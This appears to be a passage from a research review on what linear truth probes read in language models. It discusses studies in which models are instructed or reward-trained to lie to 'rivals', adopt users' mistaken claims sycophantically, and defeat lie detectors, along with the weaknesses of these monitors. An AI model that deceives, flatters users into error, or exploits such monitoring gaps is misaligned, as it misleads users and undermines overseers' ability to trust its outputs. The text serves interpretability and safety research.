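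The margin for general facts stayed positive, so the direction did not reverse completely, though it could have reversed for one topic. The argument between two copies is hard to explain as a lasting update, because neither speaker's turn changed the facts. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations adapt to the role the model is playing. But "true according to the current speaker" could be either an update about this context or a new meaning for the direction. The model's answers also flipped, so the probe may have been detecting the answer the model was likely to give.

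One better control would use facts on the same topic that the conversation doesn't affect, such as whether "chakra" is a Sanskrit word. If the readings for these facts also reverse, the direction has probably changed its meaning for that topic. Questions about the vacuum are too far from the topic to test this.

Another test would specify in the question whose account the model should use. After the chakras conversation, the experimenter could ask what a medical textbook says about chakras, and then what the assistant said about them earlier. These questions have different correct answers. A direction that tracks truth should score the correct answer higher for each question, whereas a direction that tracks the assistant's claims would score the same answer higher both times.

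*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses a third contrast, between statements that people of an era believed and statements they considered false. Suppose the model plays a medieval astronomer, who would accept "the sun goes round the earth" but reject "the earth is flat". Both statements are false by today's knowledge, so a probe that separates them must be following the astronomer's beliefs. A probe that reversed or failed on all false statements alike would not separate them.

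Experimenters could also fit a new probe on undisputed facts after the conversation and compare its direction with the old one. If the two directions agree but the readings for chakras have flipped, the first interpretation becomes more likely.

### When the context contradicts memory

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, made a comparison of this kind on four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They asked each model to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage, and subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true one. This gives one vector with context, $v_c$, and one without, $v_{nc}$. The angle between them is

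$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{v_c \cdot v_{nc}}{\lVert v_c\rVert\,\lVert v_{nc}\rVert}\right)$$

The two vectors were almost at right angles in the early layers and closest in the middle layers, but they never coincided. In some cases they moved apart again in later layers, especially when the passage contradicted what the model had probably learned in training.

Adding any text can turn the vector, so Adarsh and colleagues compared relevant passages with irrelevant ones and with nonsense. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than the controls did. Passages that agreed with it turned the vector at most 2 or 3 degrees further than the controls, and sometimes less far. In Qwen3-4B, contradicting passages turned the vector further than nonsense did, but no further than irrelevant passages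 did. The contradicting passages came from a dataset built for other, larger models, so some may not have contradicted anything these models had learned.

The name "truth vectors" is also misleading. The true response supports a true statement and refutes a false one, so the label only sets the sign of both vectors, and the angle $\theta$ between them would be the same if every label were wrong. The angle measures how a passage changes the difference between the model's state when it is about to support a statement and its state when it is about to refute it. That difference does respond to contradictions, but a large angle doesn't show that the model has accepted the passage.

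A few words can change whether a model accepts a claim that contradicts what it learned in training. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) uses contexts that say either that the grass is "definitely purple" or that there is "an unverified rumor" that it is purple. Qwen2.5-7B gave the context's colour in 90% of cases with the first kind of wording and 14% with the second. A probe that outputs "true" for purple grass only after the first kind of wording would therefore track the source's authority as well as the claim.

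Shih and colleagues fitted a direction for authority on prompts where the context and the model's knowledge agree. They then swapped only the activation component along that direction between the two wordings of prompts where context and knowledge conflict, at eight layers. They report that this closed 68% of the gap in Qwen, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in an OLMo model. But their measure adds the effects of both swaps, so a complete swap would score 200%. On average, one swap closed 34%, 28% and 15% of the gap.

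Experimenters could apply the same method to the chakras conversation by copying the value along the truth direction from a run without the conversation into one with it, then checking whether the original answer returns. It might not, even if the probe is accurate. In a test on facts about states and countries, authority directions from one topic separated the two wordings almost perfectly on the other. But changing the activations along those directions at any single layer shifted the choice of answer by less than four percentage points, compared with a natural gap of 45 to 49 points.

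### Probes for unsupported statements

Many uses require only knowing whether a sentence agrees with the text before it. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect sentences that a source text doesn't support. A model reads the source and a final sentence, and the probe reads the model's activations at the last full stop. A different model may have written the final sentence.

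The reported F1 scores combine the share of unsupported sentences that the probe finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. With Gemma-2-9B, the probe scored 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news summaries to which GPT-4.1 models had added made-up details. ContraTales is a set of short stories whose last sentence may contradict the beginning. In one, a bald character goes for a haircut. The probe scored 0.75 on these stories with the 9B model and 0.84 with the 27B model.

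ContraTales comes much closer to testing state tracking, because the reader has to notice that the last sentence can't be true in the situation described. If supported and unsupported endings are equally common, the score of 0.75 is only 0.08 above what a detector would get by calling every ending unsupported. Training Gemma-2-9B further on consistent stories, without any labelled contradictions, raised the probe's score to 0.89.

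On news summaries, the probe may be detecting new information more than falsehood, since made-up details are new by definition and a faithful summary repeats what the article contains. Two other results support this. When O'Neill and colleagues ran the probe on a million passages of ordinary text, the passages it rated as least like hallucinations were full of repeated phrases. Steering Gemma-2-2B strongly away from hallucination also made 84% of its summaries repetitive, while 35% still contained unsupported claims.

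A small edit to the conversation about the oranges could separate novelty from contradiction. The final sentence would always be "Noah left oranges in the garage", and only B's reply would change, between "he did" and "he didn't". The final sentence would contain the same amount of new wording in both versions, so a probe that detects novelty could barely tell them apart. ContraTales instead keeps the beginning of the story and changes the ending, so a probe could rely on anything unusual about the endings themselves.

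## When an edit leaves the truth alone, do probe and answer stay the same?

The probe's reading and the model's answer often change, and one can change without the other. Typos, unusual word order and translation make true and false statements harder to separate in a model's activations. Rewording exam questions turns 7 or 8% of two recent models' correct answers into wrong ones. The size of the internal change poorly predicts which answers will change from right to wrong. That depends more on how narrowly the model preferred the correct answer before the edit, and on whether the edit moves the activations in a direction that affects the answer.

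### What should stay the same

When an edit changes B's reply from "he didn't" to "he did not", the activations will change, but the probe's reading for the oranges should not. If the reading moves as far as it does when "didn't" becomes "did", the probe has detected a difference between the texts rather than a change in the garage. A test that uses only answer-changing edits would miss this.

Experimenters can check for it by comparing the typical size of $\Delta$, the change in a linear probe's reading, after the two kinds of edit.

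Most research on this question uses exam questions or facts that models learned in training, not stories in which something changes, so it applies to the oranges example only by analogy.

### Two reasons for a probe to fail

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fitted an "honesty direction" on questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and applied it to paraphrases of other questions from the set. In the five models tested, all fine-tuned on wrong answers, the AUC was only 0.52 to 0.59, where chance is 0.5. This held whether the paraphrases were made by swapping words, changing the sentence structure, or translating the question into another language and back.

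This could mean that the activations for the paraphrases no longer separate the two groups, or that they separate them just as well but along a different direction, so the old probe no longer fits.

A simple model shows why the score can't tell these apart. Suppose the readings in each group follow a normal distribution with spread $\sigma$, and the group averages are a distance $d$ apart. The best linear probe then has

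$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a rewording turns the separating direction by an angle $\theta$ and the spread is the same in every direction, the old probe picks up a gap of only $d\cos\theta$. In this invented example, $d$ starts at $3\sigma$, which gives an AUC of 0.98:

| Effect of the rewording | Old probe | Refitted probe |
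|---|---|---|
| The direction turns by 84.3 degrees | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| The gap shrinks to a tenth of its size | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Refitting means training a new probe on some reworded statements and testing it on others. If accuracy recovers, the information was still there after the rewording. If it doesn't, the representation has probably degraded, at least at that layer and token. The honesty direction was not refitted, so its low scores don't show which of these happened.

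Probes can also work on reworded text without retraining. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe for whether Qwen2-7B was reading a correct answer had an AUC of 0.998 on its training data and 0.926 on reworded answers to unseen questions. But the rewordings were mild, mostly adding a phrase such as "Simply put" before the same answer. The questions were also new, so rewording alone may have lowered the AUC by less.

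### Refitting after each rewording

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) refitted their probes after every rewording. They tested ten open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets. These include True-False, a set of simple factual statements, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects.

They used perplexity to measure how far a rewording departs from familiar text. For a statement with tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$, it is

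$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. For an OLMo model, whose training data are public, statements with higher perplexity also tended to contain word sequences that are rarer in those data.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on True-False:

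| Rewording | What it does | Perplexity | Separation of true and false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | Makes one to five random changes to characters | Rises | Falls in proportion |
| Stray punctuation | Adds a mark every 5 to 25 characters | Rises | Falls in proportion |
| "Yoda speak" | Reorders clauses, as in "Much to learn, you still have" | Rises | Falls in proportion |
| Translation | Puts the statement into French or Spanish | No measurable rise | Falls |
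| Negation | Negates the statement, which reverses its truth | No change | No change |

The probes had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original statements. Haller and colleagues trained new probes for each rewording, so the later drops in AUC can't be due to using a probe trained on the old wording. They conclude that the models' representations of truth depend on how much a statement superficially resembles the models' training data.

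Typos may make the damage look worse than it is. Five random changes to a short sentence can make a city's name unrecognisable, and then even a careful reader couldn't tell whether the statement is true.

The refitting was also incomplete, because Haller and colleagues chose the best layer for each dataset using the original statements and kept it for the reworded ones. If a model needs a few more layers to process "Yoda speak", the separation could reappear in a later layer and the test would miss it. Searching all the layers again for each rewording would show whether this happens.

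Translation is the most interesting case because the translated text is still ordinary by the model's measure. A model may write fluent French but connect fewer of its facts to French wording. Errors in the machine translation could also explain part of the fall.

### What negation shows about refitting

Negation is the only edit on the list that changes the answer. Probes trained on affirmative statements can fail badly on negated ones. This failure disappeared with refitted probes, so Haller and colleagues attribute it to the old probes and not to the models. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a similar result for six base models and their post-trained versions. In all of them, probes decoded the truth of statements with and without negation almost perfectly, even though several base models made poor use of this information in their answers.

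However, a probe refitted only on negated statements can succeed even if the model ignores the "not". For "Surat is not in India", the probe could read whether Surat is in India and give the opposite answer, and this method would be right for every statement in the set. To rule this out, a single probe has to work on both affirmative and negated statements. It then needs more than separate traces of "not" and the underlying fact, as with "leave" and "forget" in the oranges example.

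Refitting also gives the probe an advantage the model doesn't have, because the model's later layers keep the same weights whatever the wording. If a rewording rotates the direction those layers rely on, the answer may change even though a refitted probe works perfectly. It is therefore worth reporting results for the original probe, a refitted probe and a single probe trained on all the wordings. If only the refitted probe succeeds, the information is present, but in a form that depends on the wording.

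### Correct answers and fragile representations

High benchmark accuracy on a topic doesn't imply that the model's representation of it is robust. Haller and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B did well on several MMLU topics, but the stability of its separation between true and false statements varied widely across them. True and false statements about world history were well separated at first, but the separation fell sharply after minor changes to the statements. The separation for sociology was much more stable. Topics with lower perplexity, which the model had presumably seen more of in training, were not consistently more robust.

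They also compared all the MMLU questions with those the model had answered correctly. The probes did better on the second group before rewording, but their performance fell about equally on both groups (slopes of −0.53 and −0.67 against perplexity). Correctness was judged on the original wording, so the comparison doesn't show that the model kept answering correctly while its representation degraded.

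The closest comparison of probes and answers uses P(True), the probability the model gives to "correct" when asked, after six examples, whether a statement is correct. On True-False, P(True) separated true from false statements less well as perplexity rose, with a slope of −0.64, compared with −0.43 and −0.46 for the two types of probe. Negation also weakened this separation but didn't affect the probes. The answers were therefore somewhat more fragile than the activations.

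The trend with model size also differed between probes and answers. Among the Llama models, P(True) became slightly more robust with size, while the separation in the activations fell fastest in the 70B model. But the slopes are hard to compare between models. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, yet some are well below −1, which is impossible for a fully standardised slope with one predictor. If the slopes are per unit of perplexity, the same fall in AUC will look steeper for a model that predicts text better, because its perplexities span a narrower range. Not every model was clearly brittle, since Gemma-3 4B had no slope larger than its margin of error on any of the four datasets.

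### Surrounding facts with fiction

An edit can also add irrelevant text around an unchanged statement. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 open models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. They asked whether a model would stop accepting a true statement, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", once they treated other, unrelated statements as true.

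None of the added statements affects where Surat is. Some came from fiction, such as one that puts the city of Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Others used invented names that the models can't have seen, such as Norminsk, a city in Jamoates.

To test answers, Dies and colleagues put 100 of these statements in the prompt and asked whether the true statement was true, false or neither. To test probes, they labelled the added statements as true in the training data and retrained the probe. In both cases, the retraction rate is the share of accepted true statements that are no longer accepted afterwards. The table gives the median rate across models for answers and the pooled rate across models for probes, calculated from the published counts.

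| Statements treated as true | Cities: answers | Cities: probe | Word meanings: answers | Word meanings: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, with names resembling real ones | 51% | 0.8% | 49% | 5.1% |
| Invented, with names resembling fictional ones | 53% | 0.9% | 67% | 5.7% |
| From fiction | 27% | 2.2% | 34% | 5.1% |
| From fiction, and true within it | 17% | 1.8% | 29% | 4.9% |
| Random activation vectors | | 1.9% | | 4.8% |

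The models often withdrew half of their correct judgments after reading invented statements, and fewer after reading fiction. The withdrawals tended to involve ambiguous or obscure items, such as the Lima in Ohio or the word "ptomaine". Choosing "neither true nor false" also counted as a withdrawal. After 100 sentences about places that don't exist, a model may be more likely to choose that option even if its judgment about Surat hasn't changed.

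The counts give little support for Dies and colleagues' description of the probe results as qualitatively aligned with the answers. For cities, fiction caused more probe retractions than invented statements did, the reverse of the pattern in the answers. For word meanings, the two rates barely differed. Random vectors, which mean nothing, caused about as many retractions as the statements. For medicines, invented statements did cause more retractions than fiction, but again no more than random vectors did.

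The gap between 1% and 50% also doesn't show that the models' internal representations stayed stable while their answers changed. In the probe test, the model never read the added statements before the true one, so its activations for "Surat is located in India" were identical in every condition. Only the labels used to train the probe changed. The test therefore measures how far the probe's boundary moves when its training data change, which depends heavily on the type of probe. When Dies and colleagues used a difference-of-means probe on the same activations, random vectors caused it to stop accepting 40 to 79% of true statements, which they attributed to the probe's sensitivity rather than to the models.

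A fair comparison would put the 100 statements in the prompt for both tests and read the activations at the end of the true statement. Irrelevant premises shift the readings of truth probes in tests of that kind, so the low retraction rates might rise.

### Why a large change can leave the answer alone

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal changes with changes in their answers to the same questions. They used 500 MMLU questions, each with six rewrites that change sentence structure, emphasis or irrelevant detail. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly, but it answered 8.1% of the rewrites of those questions wrongly. For Gemma 4 31B, the figure was 7.2%.

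Three measurements describe each rewrite. The margin $M$ is the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong one, on the original question. The displacement $D$ is the distance between the original's and the rewrite's activations at the last prompt token. The gain is the displacement at the end of a short stretch of layers divided by the displacement at its start.

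Displacement in the middle layers did not help identify which rewrites would cause an error in Qwen. Its AUC was 0.462, slightly worse than guessing. The margin alone reached 0.869, although it describes only the original question and is therefore the same for all six rewrites. Combining the margin with displacement and gain in layers 52 to 54 raised the AUC to 0.953. In Gemma, the margin alone reached 0.787, and the combination, measured at earlier layers, reached 0.910.

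The size of the change predicts errors better when comparing rewrites of the same question. Hu and colleagues paired such rewrites so that one caused an error and the other didn't. In 68% of pairs, the rewrite that caused the error had the larger displacement at layer 52. The gain correctly identified that rewrite in 78% of pairs, and displacement and gain together did so in 81%. Internal stability therefore partly predicts answer stability, but only in late layers, and predicting well across questions requires knowing the margin.

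Hu and colleagues chose the layers using the same MMLU questions, which probably inflates the combined score. On ReClor, a separate set of reading and logic questions, the margin alone scored higher than the combination (0.956 against 0.926), though with only 15 errors. Some of the MMLU rewrites may also have changed the task. Only 261 of 600 rewrites passed a strict automatic check, but the combined score did about equally well on those that passed and those that failed.

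Geometry explains why size alone is not enough. If $\delta$ is the change in the activations and $g$ is the direction that raises the correct option's lead over the others, the new margin is approximately

$$M' \approx M + g^\top\delta = M + \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $g$ and $\delta$. The answer flips when $M'$ falls below zero. In an invented example, $M$ is 2 and $g$ has length 1. A change of length 10 at an angle of 95 degrees lowers the margin by only 0.9, so the answer stays. A change of length 3 at 150 degrees lowers it by 2.6, and the answer flips.

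Real models are not linear, and the linear approximation worked poorly from the middle of Qwen, where it predicted errors with an AUC of 0.683. The approximation can show why a large change may be harmless, but it cannot predict every answer.

### Repairing the answer

To test the role of direction, Hu and colleagues took 72 rewrites that had caused an error in Qwen and moved the activations at layer 54 halfway back towards those for the original question. This restored the correct answer in 51% of cases, compared with 3% for steps of the same length in random directions.

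Another test changed only the direction of the change, keeping its size and the gain fixed. It used 44 questions, each with a rewrite that caused an error and another that didn't. Giving the failed rewrite a direction taken from the successful one corrected 33 of the 44 answers (75%), compared with about 39% for random directions. Giving the successful rewrite a direction taken from the failed one made 34% of the correct answers wrong, compared with about 1% for random directions.

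They then looked for a smaller part of the model that could repair errors, and tried the output of an attention component at the last token. They first applied this intervention to all rewrites and found no clear average benefit. It made the activations more like those for the original question, reducing the displacement by about 10%. This helps when a rewrite has lowered the margin but hurts when it has raised it, so bringing the activations closer to the original is not enough to improve answers on average.

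After this negative result, they restricted the test to rewrites that cause errors and settled on the method before trying it on 250 new ReClor questions. Restoring the attention output of layer 54 repaired 13 of 27 errors. None of the 108 random changes of matching size, four for each error, repaired any. This is good evidence that the direction of the change contributed to those errors, but it comes from only 21 questions. The repair also requires a run on the original question, so it can't be used when the original wording isn't available.

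Another possibility is that the correction simply pushed the model towards a particular answer letter, whatever the question. To check this, the researchers put the answer options in four different orders and borrowed corrections from other questions with the same correct letter. Of 37 errors, 16 were repaired by the question's own correction. Borrowed corrections worked in 10 of 148 attempts, and random ones never worked. The letter therefore explains only a small part of the effect.

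The same test suggests that most of these errors depended on the order of the options and were not stable misunderstandings. Of the 32 rewrites that caused an error in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four. If the new wording had made the model misread the passage, the error should usually have remained when the options were reordered. More likely, the wording and the option order together changed a decision that was already close. If so, trying several wordings should help, and *Same Question, Different Answers* reports that letting a model answer its own paraphrases of a question recovers knowledge that a single wording misses.

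### Stable answers, unstable activations, and the reverse

Models that take images as well as text also keep their answers through large internal changes. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted, rotated, cropped or wrote on images before asking multiple-choice questions about them. For a small Qwen model, 37.6% of images had at least one altered version that changed the answer. Writing a suggested answer on the image moved the activations much further than shifting the image did, yet about four in five answers stayed the same. This movement isn't necessarily a fault, because the writing is part of the image and a good model should represent it without adopting the suggested answer.

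Answers and activations sometimes seem fragile together. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas with an honest and a deceptive option. Deceptive choices flipped more often than honest ones, both after a paraphrase and after the researchers added random noise to the activations. They infer that deception occupies smaller, less stable regions of the activation space.

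But the noise test also counts changed answers, so it isn't an independent measure of internal stability. The asymmetry could also be partly statistical. When the models answered without reasoning first, they favoured honesty in about 80% of cases. If each answer were an independent draw with those odds, deceptive choices would flip 80% of the time and honest ones 20%, even if both were equally stable.

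In a small counting experiment, rewording the question could change a model's internal reading without changing its answer, or the reverse. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on the same counting task in five wordings. The correct answer was 10. The researchers converted the activations just before layer 26 into next-token scores, as if they came from the last layer, and took the highest-scoring number. Under two wordings that number was 10, but the model answered 14 to one and 10 to the other. Under a third wording it was 8, and the model still answered 10. A probe at that layer would have shown no change between the first two wordings, although the answer changed, and would have shown a change on the third, although the answer was still correct.

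## What do probes read when the model is pushed to answer falsely?

Probes often read the answer the model is about to give. A prompt that instructs the model to lie, or a user's mistaken opinion that the model goes along with, can change the answer without changing the facts. Such cases are therefore a good test of whether a probe reads the truth of a proposition or the coming answer. Probes trained only on honest answers often fail this test, because the truth and the answer always match in their training data. Training on both honest and false answers can fix this, though in the clearest experiment the prompt states the truth outright.

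Suppose the conversation establishes that Noah left oranges in the garage, and the prompt then asks whether they are there and adds "answer incorrectly". A probe for the oranges' location should give the same reading as it would without that instruction, while a probe for the model's answer should switch from "yes" to "no".

### Telling a model to lie

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B whether statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" were true or false. A neutral prompt asked only for an assessment. A truthful prompt told the model that it was honest and must assess the statement correctly, and a deceptive prompt told it that it was dishonest and must assess the statement incorrectly.

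Llama answered 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the neutral and truthful prompts, but only 10% under the deceptive one. Gemma answered 98% and 16% correctly. Long and colleagues write that all the models they tested readily follow deceptive instructions, but Mistral-7B still answered 92% of these statements correctly under the deceptive prompt, so a probe on it would show little about lying.

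They trained separate linear probes for each prompt and layer, on the activations at the last token before the answer. The label was the output the prompt called for, so under the deceptive prompt it was the opposite of the truth. In Llama, the more accurate of their two probe types was near chance up to layer 8 and reached 79 to 86% accuracy at layer 16 under all three prompts.

Long and colleagues infer from this that the factual signal survives and that later layers change which word the model outputs. The probes can't show that, because reversing every label in a training set only reverses a linear probe's direction and leaves its accuracy the same. Each of these probes would therefore score equally well whether it was trained to predict the truth or the model's answer. The explanation also assumes that a single probe predicts the output under all three prompts. Such a probe would be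 reading the answer, since its prediction would be the opposite of the truth whenever the model had to lie.

To find where the activations change, they used sparse autoencoders, which express each activation vector as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They averaged the features over all the statements for each prompt and compared the averages. In Llama, the deceptive and truthful averages diverged most sharply between layers 10 and 16, and in Gemma the difference peaked at layer 21. The truthful and neutral averages stayed close throughout.

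This shows where the instruction has an effect, but it would not reveal a reversal in how the model represents truth. With equal numbers of true and false statements, a feature that swapped its values for the two groups would keep the same average. Long and colleagues also found individual features that were active almost exclusively under one prompt, but those could be detecting only that the prompt asks for a lie. The researchers ran no interventions to find out what these features do.

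### When truth and answer share a label

*The Truth Was Never Gone* separates the two labels with a simple game. The prompt states that an access flag is 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes from trial to trial. Here L stands for 0 and K for 1:

| | Ally, flag is 0 | Ally, flag is 1 | Rival, flag is 0 | Rival, flag is 1 |
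|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer the task calls for | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Letter | L | K | K | L |

For allies, the truth and the answer are identical, so a probe trained only on allies could be reading either. For rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUCs as a truth probe and as an answer probe must add up to one:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{truth}}$$

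This follows from the labels alone. If a truth probe scores 0.1 on rivals, the same probe scores 0.9 as an answer probe. A score far below chance therefore doesn't show that the model has lost or hidden the truth, because the probe's readings are still strongly but inversely related to it.

Two earlier studies of deception reported AUCs of about 0.37 for their probes. The paper claims only that a low score isn't enough to determine what happened inside the model, not that shared labels caused those results.

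### Training on lies as well

In the main experiment, Gemma-2-9B received rewards for lying to rivals until it lied to them every time. At the final layer, the truth probe trained on allies had an average AUC of 0.006 on rivals across three training runs. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 in all three.

The second probe had about 700 training examples and the first about 350, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The flag's value was still decodable, though. The probe can't have succeeded by adding up separate signals for the upcoming answer and the speaker's role, because the flag depends on their combination, as with "leave" and "forget" in the oranges example.

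The result depended on the layer. At earlier layers, the probe trained on allies also ranked rival trials correctly. In one run, its AUC on those trials had fallen to 0.354 by layer 26 of 42 and was 0.008 at layer 27. An experimenter who tested only a middle layer would have found a good truth probe and missed that its ranking was reversed at the last layer.

The readings do not always reverse, either. One Llama model and one Mistral model learned to always give rivals the same value, regardless of the flag, so they answered falsely in about half of the rival trials. This could be mistaken for partly learned deception. Their probes, trained on ally trials, scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials.

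The biggest limitation is that the prompt states the flag's value, so the probe may be reading a leftover copy of a digit. In a harder version, the model must compute the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma, a probe trained on both roles was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, whereas the stated value was readable by layer 4. This is better evidence that the probe reads a computed fact, and is closer to the oranges example. But no model lied reliably in this version, so the most striking result applies only to stated facts.

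There is also little evidence that the model uses what the more accurate probe reads. Adding that probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a Gemma model that lied because of an instruction, the ally-trained probe's direction changed the answers more than the more accurate probe's did.

### Keeping one probe or training a new one

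The paper also compares 14 wordings of the instruction to lie to rivals, all on the same Llama-3.1-8B model. New probes trained on allies for each wording had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals. A single frozen probe, trained on a reference wording, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them, so the low AUCs probably don't mean that some wordings reversed the model's representation of the truth. For one wording, both probes were perfect on allies, but on the same rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986.

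Freezing the probe isn't always better. When the paper applied a frozen probe from the stated-flag game to the queues, its AUC fell as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000. But a new probe can settle on a different label that happens to fit. The paper's recommendations follow from these results:

- Train truth probes on honest and deceptive examples together, if labelled deceptive examples exist.
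- Report one frozen probe alongside the retrained ones.
- Vary which symbol stands for which answer.
- Report how often the model lies separately for each true value, which would expose a model that always gives the same answer.
- Read the activations at positions that play the same role in each model's prompt format, and report the uncertainty of every score.

The first recommendation is the hardest to follow outside the laboratory, because someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying has no labelled lies to train a probe on.

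### Other things that go together with truth

A truth probe can mistakenly pick up signals other than the answer the model is about to give. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The models played characters such as a flat-earther, who would deny established facts. Many of the probes failed to separate true from false answers, particularly when both appeared under the same character's prompt, so that the prompt gave no clue to which answers were true.

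To find out why, they built three test sets in which truth conflicts with something it usually accompanies. In one, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. In another, false answers are more likely than true ones. In the third, a character privately believes the false answer. Every earlier probe failed at least one test, but a new probe passed all three after training on elementary facts that included answers in conflict with the instructions.

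These tests count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so a probe that perfectly tracked the flat-earther's beliefs would fail.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) found a similar problem with probes for whether an answer is correct. The probes often ranked wrong answers that the model confidently endorsed above right answers that it confidently rejected.

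A probe trained on one kind of falsehood may not detect another. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained separate probes on Llama-3.3-70B with statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds of statement, but its AUC was only about 0.55 on answers where the model gave in to a user's opinion. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including answers that gave in to users, did well on every one.

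### Does a sycophancy probe add anything to the text?

Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's error. A reader can detect it from the text alone when a reply begins "You are absolutely right to challenge me!", so it is particularly important to compare probes with a text-only baseline.

Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, provides one for four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model read a conversation in which a user shared some personal worries, then asked a science question and suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko looked for the sentences in the reasoning that committed the model to the user's error. To measure a sentence's effect, he had the model continue 20 times from just before it and 20 times from just after it, and compared how often the final answer was correct. The results below are for sentences that changed this share by at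 least 20 percentage points:

| Model | Linear probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

Probes on the activations do much better than predictions from the text alone in the Llama model, little or no better in the Qwen models, and worse in Falcon. For sentences with an effect of at least 50 points, the probes led by 3 to 5 points in the Qwen models. Falcon combines attention with another type of component that carries its own running state, and Duszenko suggests that the signal may be in that component, which the probes didn't read.

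Even the 15-point lead in Llama is hard to interpret. The activations at the end of a sentence reflect everything before it, while a classifier given only the sentence lacks that context. A fairer baseline would be given all the text up to that point. Many of the sentences also come from the same conversations, so the probe could have recognised a conversation if it appeared in both the training and test sets.

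Duszenko kept only questions that a model answered correctly more than half the time without pressure. This excludes most questions whose answers the model doesn't know, but a model that is right six times out of ten will still make some ordinary errors that happen to match the user's suggestion.

The probes were right 55 to 68% of the time at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and 73 to 78% of the time at the sentences themselves. This rise fits Duszenko's conclusion that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning. But the 68%, from the smallest model, is well above the 50% expected by chance, so the prompt may already have had some effect in that model.

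*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* found smaller gaps between probes and text classifiers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had an AUC of 0.91 for agreement with factual errors, compared with 0.88 for the text classifier. For agreement with opinions, the probe had 0.92 and the classifier had 0.84. These probes read the activations at the end of the finished reply, so they can't show whether the model had changed its assessment before it began to write. A Llama probe trained on factual errors scored only 0.61 on opinions.

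In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when a model dropped a correct answer after the user asked "are you sure?" In Gemma-3-4B, a probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate, but they report no text-only comparison. The model dropped about 41% of its correct answers, and steering the residual stream along the probe directions barely changed that share. Steering a small set of attention heads lowered it to 34%.

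Steering along a truthfulness direction from earlier work made Gemma's answers more accurate but didn't make it less likely to give in. Giving in to a user therefore seems to be represented partly separately from saying something false, which may be why truth probes do badly on sycophancy.

### A changed assessment or a changed answer?

When a model adopts a user's error, it may still assess the claim as false, or the user may have convinced it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tried to distinguish these cases from behaviour alone, using two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They added a user's mistaken belief to exam questions, and the prompt said either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. A model that was only deferring to the user should have answered correctly in private, but the user's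 belief had about the same effect in both conditions.

This suggests that the models changed their assessment. However, both prompts also said that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have removed much of the reason to please the user even when the user could see the answer. Varying the source of the claim gives better evidence. The models adopted the same false claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it was the user's own belief, so they seem to treat claims in the prompt as evidence.

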